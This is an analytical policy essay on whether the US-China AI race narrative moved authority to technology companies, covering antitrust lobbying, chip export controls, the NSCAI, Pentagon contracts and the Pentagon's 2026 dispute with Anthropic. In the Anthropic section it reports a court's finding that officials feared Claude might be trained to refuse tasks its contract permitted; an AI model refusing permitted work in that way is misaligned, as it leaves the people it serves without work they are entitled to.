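If lenders believe that the government would rescue a company, they charge it less interest long before any rescue. On $10 billion of debt, a reduction of two percentage points saves the company $200 million a year. But the evidence that lenders can count on a rescue is thin. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing that pays for AI infrastructure, and withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, then still at the White House, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. So someone who believes in the race can want the industry to survive without minding much which companies are in it. But Sacks wrote this while share prices were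 high, so it is a poor guide to what a president would do in a crash.

### Who spread the argument

*When the Chips are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Yi-Ling Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, traces how technology companies used the China race to advance their policies. In her history for Transformer, which is based largely on that paper, Liu writes that the companies invoked China in support of export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told her, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal.

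Liu discloses that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic. Liu criticises both companies, as well as think tanks the foundation supported, so she does not seem to be protecting organisations linked to it. But her conclusion that the race story is dangerous fits the foundation's long-standing concern with global catastrophes.

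Companies, state actors and pundits all spread the story of an AI race. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed academic and policy writing on the subject and found that state actors and pundits did much of the framing, though critics say the story serves technology firms and defence contractors. A Chinese government plan set off the American alarm in 2017, and politicians have their own reasons to invoke a foreign rival. If officials would have talked about a race anyway, a company that repeats their words is supporting a policy more than inventing one.

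### The antitrust and privacy bills

The transfer claim grew out of a fight over whether Congress should rein in the largest technology companies. An early example is Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate about facial recognition. The AI Now Institute describes it as an objection to consent requirements, but in the same answer Zuckerberg agreed that companies should get special consent for such sensitive features. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes for the hearing, which included a blunter reply in case a senator asked about splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people were also worried about the size and power of Chinese companies, and that "these companies are not going to be broken up".

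In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of bills aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group that counted all four companies as members, published a paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security. The table shows the paper's objections to four of the bills.

| Bill | What it would have done | The lobby group's objection |
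|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them | Platforms would find it harder to resist malicious activity |
| ACCESS Act | Made platforms let users move their data and connect with rival services | Platforms might have to share data with foreign entities |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Barred the largest platforms from buying most actual or potential rivals | Foreign competitors would not face the same limits |
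| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Stopped platforms from owning businesses that give them a conflict of interest | American firms would lose ground to foreign ones |

A law that forces Facebook to open its systems to other companies could open them to a Chinese company, so that objection deserved an answer, and whoever drafts the law has to exclude that possibility. The worry that a Chinese firm might buy the start-up that Google could not is weaker, because the American government already reviews foreign purchases and can block those that threaten national security. Other opponents of the bills argued for leaving the companies alone because of AI, and warned against "dismantling US firms that invest heavily in AI".

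Twelve former senior security officials then wrote a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Those ties don't refute the letter, but readers needed to know about them to judge whether its expert advice was disinterested.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also helped to found the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, in 2020. The group campaigned against the antitrust bills with warnings about China and continued after the bills failed. In 2025, Transformer reports, it ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race and the need to "protect America's competitive edge". Doug Kelly, its chief executive, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called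 for international cooperation on AI regulation, Kelly claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". A group that Meta funds thus treated a call for regulation as a success for foreign propaganda, which is very close to what AI Now describes.

Yet the argument met resistance inside the government from the start. In an executive order of July 2021, Joe Biden wrote that the answer to foreign monopolies was "the promotion of competition and innovation by firms small and large". Beijing also weakened Sandberg's contrast by tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. It may not have been promoting fair competition, since some scholars think it acted to make the companies follow its industrial policy.

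The dispute over privacy followed a similar course. In September 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the federal American Data Privacy and Protection Act, then a bill, could make American companies less competitive while the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". Opponents of privacy rules often assumed that Chinese companies could use personal data as they liked. By then China had a growing body of data protection law, while the United States still had no general federal privacy law. It is unclear, however, how well China enforces its law, especially against the state.

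### Why the bills failed

None of the four antitrust bills became law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in January 2022 by 16 votes to 6, with five Republicans in favour. But Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, never brought it to a vote of the full Senate, and all four bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023. Congress did pass a much smaller measure in December 2022, which raised the fees for large mergers and let state attorneys general keep antitrust cases in the courts where they had filed them. The privacy bill passed its House committee by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the House floor.

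The AI Now Institute rightly lists the arms race among the key arguments that opponents made against these bills, but it is much harder to show that the argument defeated them. The committees heard it and approved the bills anyway. Tom Cotton, one of the Senate's fiercest critics of China, introduced the Senate version of the merger bill with Klobuchar. The sponsors of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act also changed its definitions so that it could cover large foreign-owned services such as TikTok, which partly answered the complaint that only American companies would suffer.

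The bills failed for many ordinary reasons. The companies lobbied hard and paid for advertisements claiming that the bills would ruin services people liked. Some Democrats feared that the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would stop platforms from removing harmful posts, and California's senators were uneasy about a law aimed at companies from their state. Schumer had little floor time and wanted to be sure of 60 votes. The privacy bill ran into trouble over a dispute that had almost nothing to do with China. It would have overridden state laws, and Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, objected that it offered Californians less protection than they already had.

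The China argument may still have mattered to a few senators. A leader short of time avoids votes he might lose, and a letter from twelve former security officials gives a hesitant senator a respectable reason to stay undecided. Nobody knows how many senators the argument moved, and the bills might well have died without it. "Transfer" is an odd word for the result, since Congress gave Facebook and Google no new powers and only let them keep the ones the bills would have taken away.

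The government's antitrust lawsuits got further than the bills, even under a president who constantly talks about winning the AI race. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. The Trump administration continued that case and the one against Meta, and the AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that Google planned to argue that a break-up would harm national security. The Justice Department still asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but it dropped an earlier demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies. That supports AI Now's view that these cases were never going to affect the industry's power over AI. In September 2025, the judge refused to order the sale of Chrome, largely because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

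### Sincere speakers and profitable arguments

Many people who talk about the race believe what they say. Rendall and colleagues think American promoters of the race have greatly exaggerated China's pursuit of superintelligence, but accept that some of these promoters probably believe their own story. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said that people on both sides sincerely see a race, but doubted that competition with China drives most American policy.

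Zuckerberg's record shows how hard it is to judge motives. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese companies. The warning suited Facebook, which by then faced the threat of regulation. But he has continued to give such warnings ever since, and in August 2026 he was still recommending "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may have both lost hope of entering China and come to believe in the threat.

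Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay in 2024 that called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, which according to Transformer manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. His investments are at least as good evidence that he meant what he wrote as that he was advertising the fund, since a person who really expected an AI race would also buy shares in chip makers.

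A company can be right about a foreign threat even if it is insincere and profits from the warning. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of public dollars to match it. The claim was investigated, and one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Few outsiders can check such claims as well as an intelligence agency can. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats, and point out that those groups also had privileged access to information. Officials therefore have reason to test what companies tell them about China, but little reason to assume it is false.

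### The fight over chips

Technology companies disagree sharply about what the race requires on chips, though they would probably agree if race framing simply served them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, tightened the October 2022 limits on chip sales to China in 2023 and again in 2024. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, responded with weaker chips for China, including the H20, that fell just below each new limit.

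In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would also need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government defended the policy as a way to win the AI race, but it was costly for America's most important AI supplier. Nvidia had built up stock for Chinese customers and had few other buyers for it, so it reported a $4.5 billion charge, in a quarter in which it still made a profit of nearly $19 billion. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites the charge as evidence of how much the controls disrupted the market.

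Supporters of the controls say that computing power will decide the contest. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls it the likely decisive factor and says the United States and its allies are well ahead in it. In a debate that IT Brief New Zealand reported, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund cited DeepSeek's complaints about the chip shortage as evidence that the controls work. On this view, every good chip that goes to China reduces the American lead.

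Opponents of the controls also want America to win. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, resisted stronger controls too. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated controls have pushed other countries from American suppliers to local ones, which gives China an opening. Sacks has a similar idea of winning, in which refusing to sell only helps Chinese rivals.

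Each company's position fits its business. Nvidia sells chips and wants more customers, while Anthropic uses chips, competes with Chinese developers and supports the controls. Either could be right even if its motives are selfish. But their disagreement shows that the race argument is too flexible to favour the whole industry, because a company and its competitor can usually each find a version that supports what they already wanted.

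The government then changed course. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Donald Trump in person, and in August 2025 the company agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for licences. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Many security experts were furious. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to business leaders who had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls, and suggests the controls may have spurred Chinese innovation as much as they contained it. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening as a sign that the American government is not consistently racing.

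The AI Now Institute acknowledges that the controls hurt chip companies, and had already called the race "a double-edged sword" for them. It also describes how Nvidia gained from nationalism elsewhere. The company coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce, and it sells the chips needed for this. The European Commission, for example, announced a €20 billion programme for "gigafactories" that would each contain about 100,000 AI chips. Governments' fear of falling behind can therefore lose Nvidia customers in China while bringing it customers in Europe.

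### Four questions for each case

The argument over Nvidia went in circles partly because people asked whether "the industry" had gained. More specific questions are easier to answer:

1. Who made the decision before the change, and who makes it now?
2. Who invoked the race, and when?
3. Which steps of public scrutiny took place, and which did officials skip?
4. Who gained or lost money or authority?

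Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 to most Chinese customers without a licence. The Commerce Department then began requiring one, and by August the president was negotiating the government's share of the revenue from those sales. People for and against the sales both invoked the race. There was almost no public scrutiny of either decision. The government told Nvidia about the licence requirement by letter and negotiated its 15 per cent share in private, and Congress voted on neither. Nvidia lost billions and then recovered the right to sell, although Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the H20. The clearest gain in authority went to the president. Critics of the race argument are right to worry about decisions made in private, but in this case the government imposed one on a company.

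A gain for companies is weak evidence of a transfer by itself, because almost any policy that promotes AI will enrich the firms that make it, just as a road programme enriches builders. To show a transfer, critics must show that a decision moved away from people who answer to the public, or that public money went to a firm without a fair chance for others to object. They must also show that the race argument made a difference, since sometimes a company would have won with an ordinary argument about jobs.

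Several findings would therefore count against the claim. Companies might lose money or authority because of the race, as Nvidia did in April 2025. Officials might invoke the race but still hold hearings, publish the documents and take a recorded vote, in which case the argument hid very little. A similar change might also occur where nobody mentioned China, for example in another country or before 2017. Evidence that officials had settled on a policy before anyone invoked the race would also help the companies' defence, because an argument made after a decision cannot have caused it. Critics have to accept such findings, because no evidence could show them to be wrong if they counted each company's profit as proof of the transfer and explained away each loss.

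## AI in US defence and government, from advisory commission to contracts

The race argument reached American defence policy partly through an advisory body that included executives of companies likely to sell AI to the Pentagon. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 and gave it $10 million and 15 members. Leaders of six congressional committees chose twelve of them, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, became vice-chairman. The members also included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratories; and Andrew Moore, who headed AI at Google Cloud. Most of the others came from universities,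 research institutes and investment firms.

The commissioners approved their 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. Marine Corps Times (2021) reported their warning that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI, and would probably do so within a decade if Washington did not act. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* critically quotes their complaint that the government "still operates at human speed, not machine speed". They thought slow adoption would leave the next generation to face a modern enemy with old equipment.

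Their main recommendations were these:

- Defence: the Pentagon should be "AI-ready" by 2025 and spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, up from about $1.5 billion.
- Civilian research: federal funding should double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition*.
- Chips: the country should stay two generations ahead of China, with a large tax credit for manufacturers.
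- Weapons: the United States should reject a global ban on autonomous weapons, which the commissioners expected China and Russia to ignore, but seek a promise from both never to automate the use of nuclear weapons.
- Safeguards: federal agencies should assess the risks of their AI systems, an independent auditor should check them, and a task force should propose legal limits.

VentureBeat reports that Moore and Horvitz abstained on the two chapters containing the $8 billion and $32 billion proposals because of perceived conflicts of interest. CNBC (2022) found that Schmidt had invested directly in several AI start-ups while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule, but quoted one critic who called it "absolutely a conflict of interest". *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024), from the watchdog group Campaign for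 Accountability, alleges that Schmidt's foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. If so, his foundation also stood to gain from Chinese success, which weakens the idea that he raised the alarm only for profit.

### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The commission initially worked in private, holding five closed full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 without announcing any of them in the government's official journal. It received more than 100 briefings in its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and open government, asked for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. EPIC received neither and sued in September 2019.

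EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act makes agencies hand over existing documents on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act makes advisory bodies announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover the commission's records because the commission only gave advice and had no independent power, so it was not an "agency". EPIC pointed out that Congress had set up the commission as an "establishment in the executive branch", and that the Act covers any such establishment. Judge Trevor McFadden agreed with EPIC in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019). He noted that Congress had exempted a different commission from the Act in the same law, so it knew how to grant an exemption and had not granted one here.

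After this defeat, the government argued that because the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, and that obeying both laws would waste public resources. It also claimed that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted the commission. EPIC replied that they were temporary and worked only occasionally. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), McFadden again sided with EPIC, noting that the members all had other jobs and that the commission had an expiry date. He answered the question of whether it was an advisory commission with "Of course it is." In June 2020 he ordered it to announce its meetings, open them to the public, and make its records available.

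The government defended the commission's closed meetings with arguments about definitions and paperwork, without relying on competition with China. This counts slightly against the transfer claim, since officials often prefer privacy whatever the subject. But the closed meetings gave executives of four large suppliers more than a year to shape the commission's advice before outsiders could listen.

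When it settled the case, EPIC (2021) reported that the commission had disclosed thousands of pages, including papers from the closed working groups and an internal report on Chinese surveillance. The report described "draconian" consequences but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. EPIC also obtained emails that showed Schmidt's close relations with members of Congress. According to EPIC, the records showed that his ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, when a dozen is usual, but the government withheld the form itself.

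The lawsuit opened up the commission's process but did not much change its result. The commission met in public for the nine months before it approved its final report. EPIC used that time to ask for binding limits on government AI, but the commissioners recommended assessments and audits instead. EPIC complained that they had kicked "the can down the road".

### What happened to the recommendations

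Several of the commission's ideas became law before it finished its work, through the previous defence policy bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. Congress passed subsidies and a tax credit for chip makers in 2022. One commissioner, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House, and Transformer names him among the people behind the export controls of October 2022. Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director later founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Schmidt's money.

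Research funding fell far short of what the commissioners wanted. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, still less than a quarter of the $8 billion target. The commission's starting figure of $1.5 billion used a different count, and its staff warned of large errors in the data. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but most of that was for drones and other unmanned vehicles, so it is hard to compare with the earlier figures. Federal spending on civilian AI research was roughly $3 billion a year in the mid-2020s, about a tenth of what the commissioners had proposed for 2026. Congress has not created the independent auditor either.

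A warning about China from well-connected people was therefore not enough to get them everything they asked for. Public research funding fell well short of their request, although that part of the plan would have spread money most widely.

### The case for buying faster

The commissioners had good reasons to want the Pentagon to change how it buys. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* describes a department that allocates money through a process almost unchanged since 1961 and spends heavily on equipment designed for the Cold War. Most service members used powerful computers only for slides, spreadsheets and email. The paperwork was so slow that bidding for defence work made no economic sense for many start-ups.

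These delays matter more for software than for ships, because an army has to update its software quickly to keep up with an enemy. A new programme usually waits about two years for its first funding, whereas both armies in Ukraine have changed their drones' software within weeks to get round the other side's jamming.

Old tools also require more staff. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied a US Army corps that used Maven, a system that helps soldiers find targets in satellite images and other data. She reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do work that had taken a targeting cell of some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The comparison comes from exercises and does not show how many targets were correctly identified, but even a much smaller saving in staff would be a strong reason to buy the software.

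Palantir, the data-analysis company that now supplies Maven, challenged slow procurement in court before talk of an AI race began. In 2016 it sued the Army for planning to develop a new intelligence system without checking whether a commercial product would meet its needs. Palantir won and later got much of the work. In this case, an outsider's lawsuit improved procurement by letting another company compete.

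### Ceilings and money spent

The table gives the main AI and cloud agreements that the Pentagon made with these companies.

| Supplier | Date | How the Pentagon bought | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | January 2022 | Blanket purchase agreement, under which offices may place orders | $249 million |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | December 2022 | Cloud contract; the Pentagon invited only these four | $9 billion, shared |
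| Palantir, for Maven | May 2024, enlarged in May 2025 | Army contract; the online tender drew one bid | $480 million, then about $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Other transaction agreement | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Google and xAI | July 2025 | Other transaction agreements | $200 million each |
| Palantir, for the whole Army | August 2025 | One agreement in place of 75 earlier ones | $10 billion over ten years |

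A contract's ceiling is the most the government may order under it, but news reports often treat it as money paid. According to its notice of the OpenAI award, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, or 1 per cent of the ceiling. Agencies had ordered about $1 billion under the cloud contract by the summer of 2024. Palantir's revenue from the US government was about $1.2 billion in 2024. The Army agreement would be a large gain for the company if the Army ordered everything the agreement allows, but the Army has not promised to.

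An other transaction agreement is a contract that is exempt from most federal purchasing rules. The law allows these agreements for prototypes and requires competition only as far as practicable. The commissioners had urged the Pentagon to use such methods more. These methods save time but leave outsiders less to examine. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how his department had chosen xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a decision that an ordinary tender would have documented more fully.

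All four companies with serving executives on the commission ended up sharing the cloud contract. But the Pentagon had begun planning a giant cloud purchase in 2017, before the commission existed, and few other American companies could have supplied it, so the overlap is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. Transformer recounts that Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and lists the $249 million agreement among his company's rewards. Wang gave that testimony in July 2023, however, eighteen months after the agreement. The race argument may well have helped these companies to grow, but it is a less convincing explanation of how they won government contracts in the first place.

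### AI for a dollar

Civilian agencies adopted AI chatbots quickly in 2025. In July, the Action Plan called on agencies to give frontier models to every employee whose work could benefit from them. Two weeks later, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price within a week and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then offered a price of 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered 42 cents for 18 months.

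Taxpayers gained at first, but agencies could find it hard to leave when the offer ends. If 50,000 employees of a department had built their routines around one chatbot and the supplier began charging $20 a month for each of them, the department would have to pay $12 million a year or change supplier and retrain everyone. In a similar case, ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given agencies free security upgrades during Joe Biden's presidency, and that many found it too costly to leave once they had to pay.

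Several reviews applied to these purchases, though none directly addressed that risk. A federal security programme had to clear the products. Agencies must write a privacy assessment when they buy technology that handles personal information. White House rules from April 2025 directed agencies to avoid dependence on a single vendor, and to test AI and assess its impact before using it in "high-impact" decisions, such as who receives a benefit. But an agency's own AI chief can waive the testing and assessment, which mostly don't apply to a chatbot that drafts memos. American law doesn't provide for an advance review of how a price offer affects competition. Agencies may also make purchases below $10,000 without asking for rival quotes, so a price of one dollar removes one of the usual occasions for comparing suppliers.

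The rival offers gave agencies a choice of four suppliers, more competition than the Army had for Maven. Whether that competition lasts will depend on what agencies pay when the introductory prices run out.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

The government also used AI for work that had little to do with China. Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office to cut spending and staff, and Musk led it in practice until May 2025. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote an AI tool to identify contracts the department could cancel. ProPublica found that the tool read only the first few pages of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. The department replied that its staff had checked the results before cancelling any contracts.

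DOGE also built a tool to choose regulations for repeal. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE aimed to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal rules, and that the housing department had used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. The public notice and comment period normally required to repeal a rule still applied, but the public could not comment on how software had drawn up the list. ML Strategies describes a lawsuit against several agencies, including the housing department, over unanswered requests for records about AI in rulemaking.

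EPIC's earlier argument came up again in 2025, when a watchdog group asked for DOGE's records and the government replied that DOGE only advised the president and was not an agency. A district judge thought it probably was one. The Supreme Court then limited the evidence the group could demand, and on the same day let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a privacy case continued.

DOGE shifted decisions away from career officials and made them less visible to the public, much as critics of the race argument fear. But Trump and Musk justified DOGE by citing waste and fraud, so a government evidently does not need a foreign rival to justify using AI without much scrutiny.

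### The Defense Department and Anthropic

An AI company's terms of use can limit what the armed forces do with its products, and most of the large developers have relaxed theirs. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024 to allow military use, Meta opened its models to national security agencies that November, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic also relaxed its terms but kept two limits, and in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make the company drop them.

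The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Defence staff could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. While they were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the agreement worth up to $200 million.

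In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". In his memorandum he treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect AI, which is the race argument applied to the military. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

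Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the military. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

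On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the country would never let a "woke company" dictate how its military fights. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

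The department had a serious argument. Anthropic, unlike the president, is not elected. Commanders need to know before a battle that their software will work, and an army would not buy missiles whose maker kept a say over the targets. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a lawyer at a pro-Trump think tank objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the department could simply decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Refusing a contract leaves a company free to sell elsewhere, whereas Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's business with every defence contractor.

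The department had used two different laws against Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute. They reached opposite results:

- California: on 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum, most of which rested on a claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. The government had since backed away from that claim.
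- Washington: on 25 September the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas is quoted as finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

Both findings can be true, because a company that cannot change a model it has delivered can still train the next one to refuse. But Lin found no sign that officials really expected sabotage. Right after the ban they were still negotiating with Anthropic, and they later discussed working with it on its newer model, Mythos.

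The appeals court had been deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation. The judges, quoted by MeriTalk, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

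This case counts against the transfer claim, because authority moved from a company to the executive branch and the company lost money, though its competitors may gain it. AI Now partly foresaw this when it wrote that the Trump administration would probably expect companies to serve the state's interests more closely. The dispute also shows how much the government already depended on the company. The department's removal order allowed up to 180 days to take Claude out of its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

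The public had little say in the limits on military AI or in the attempt to remove them. Before 2026, a private contract set two limits that Congress had never voted on, and Hegseth tried to remove them by memorandum, also without a vote. Congress could settle the matter by deciding which surveillance and autonomous weapons the law allows. Most of what outsiders know about the decision, including the emails and the four-page memorandum, became public because Anthropic sued.

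## Copyright and the claim that AI training is a national security matter

Lawsuits have also revealed how AI companies obtain the text they train on. A developer copies an enormous amount of writing and turns it into numbers, from which a language model learns to predict the next word. Much of it is under copyright, and most of its authors never agreed to the copying. American law allows copying without permission if it is "fair use", which judges decide case by case. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

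The first and last factors usually matter most. A use is "transformative" if it adds something new and serves a different purpose from the original. Google, for example, scanned millions of books so that people could search them for a word and see a few lines around it, and a federal appeals court approved this in 2015. When judges examine the effect on the market, they may also consider the public benefits of the copying, which could include national security if someone showed that the copying served it.

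### What licences would cost

Existing deals give a rough idea of prices. In 2024 HarperCollins told some of its authors that a technology company would pay $5,000 to use a book in training for three years, split equally between author and publisher. The Wall Street Journal reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI that year was worth more than $250 million over five years. A million books at the HarperCollins price would cost $5 billion. OpenAI, which announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could have paid that, but a start-up with $50 million could not.

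Web pages are harder to license because they have so many owners. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has long defended this kind of copying, argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions. If a developer set aside $5 billion for five billion pages, each page would earn its owner a dollar, less than it would cost to find the owner and agree a contract.

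### From Chinese data to an American right

In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the White House that applying fair use to AI was "a matter of national security". This was the submission with more than 30 references to China, if one counts "PRC" and "CCP", and it also asked for relief from state AI laws. Its argument about copyright has four steps:

1. The Chinese state supports its AI industry, so Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted works.
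2. More data makes better models.
3. Without fair use, American developers would lose access to those works.
4. The American lead is narrow, so "the race for AI is effectively over" if that happens.

The first step is plausible, although China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data. It is unclear how strictly officials enforce this.

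The third step is the weakest, because it equates having to pay for a work with losing access to it. American law has separated the two in music since 1909. A singer can record her own version of a released song without the songwriter's permission if she pays a rate that officials set. A similar licence for AI training would let American developers use every text that a Chinese rival could use, and only the price would remain in dispute. Someone would still have to divide the money, and Sag's objection about billions of works applies to that task.

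Paying for licences could slow a developer by leaving it less money for chips. Suppose a company with $40 billion to spend on computing has to use $5 billion of it for licences. If its computing power normally grows fourfold each year, having an eighth less would set it back about five weeks. That delay would noticeably shorten a lead of six to nine months but would not eliminate it.

Losing the works altogether could hurt much more, and outsiders cannot say how much. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and their partners trained two small models on only public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from two years earlier. The result is weak evidence about frontier models, which need far more text.

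OpenAI also argued that stricter rules would do little for creators, since China would ignore them. But an American novelist is better off if an American company pays her, whatever Chinese companies do. Most of the harm to creators is domestic, like the pollution in Cass Sunstein's comparison with the Clean Air Act.

Google sent the White House a 12-page submission on the same day. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the submission supported copyright exceptions that would let developers train AI on any publicly available protected work. Google said such exceptions spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. This is a better argument than OpenAI's because it identifies a real source of delay, but a fixed-rate licence would also avoid the negotiations.

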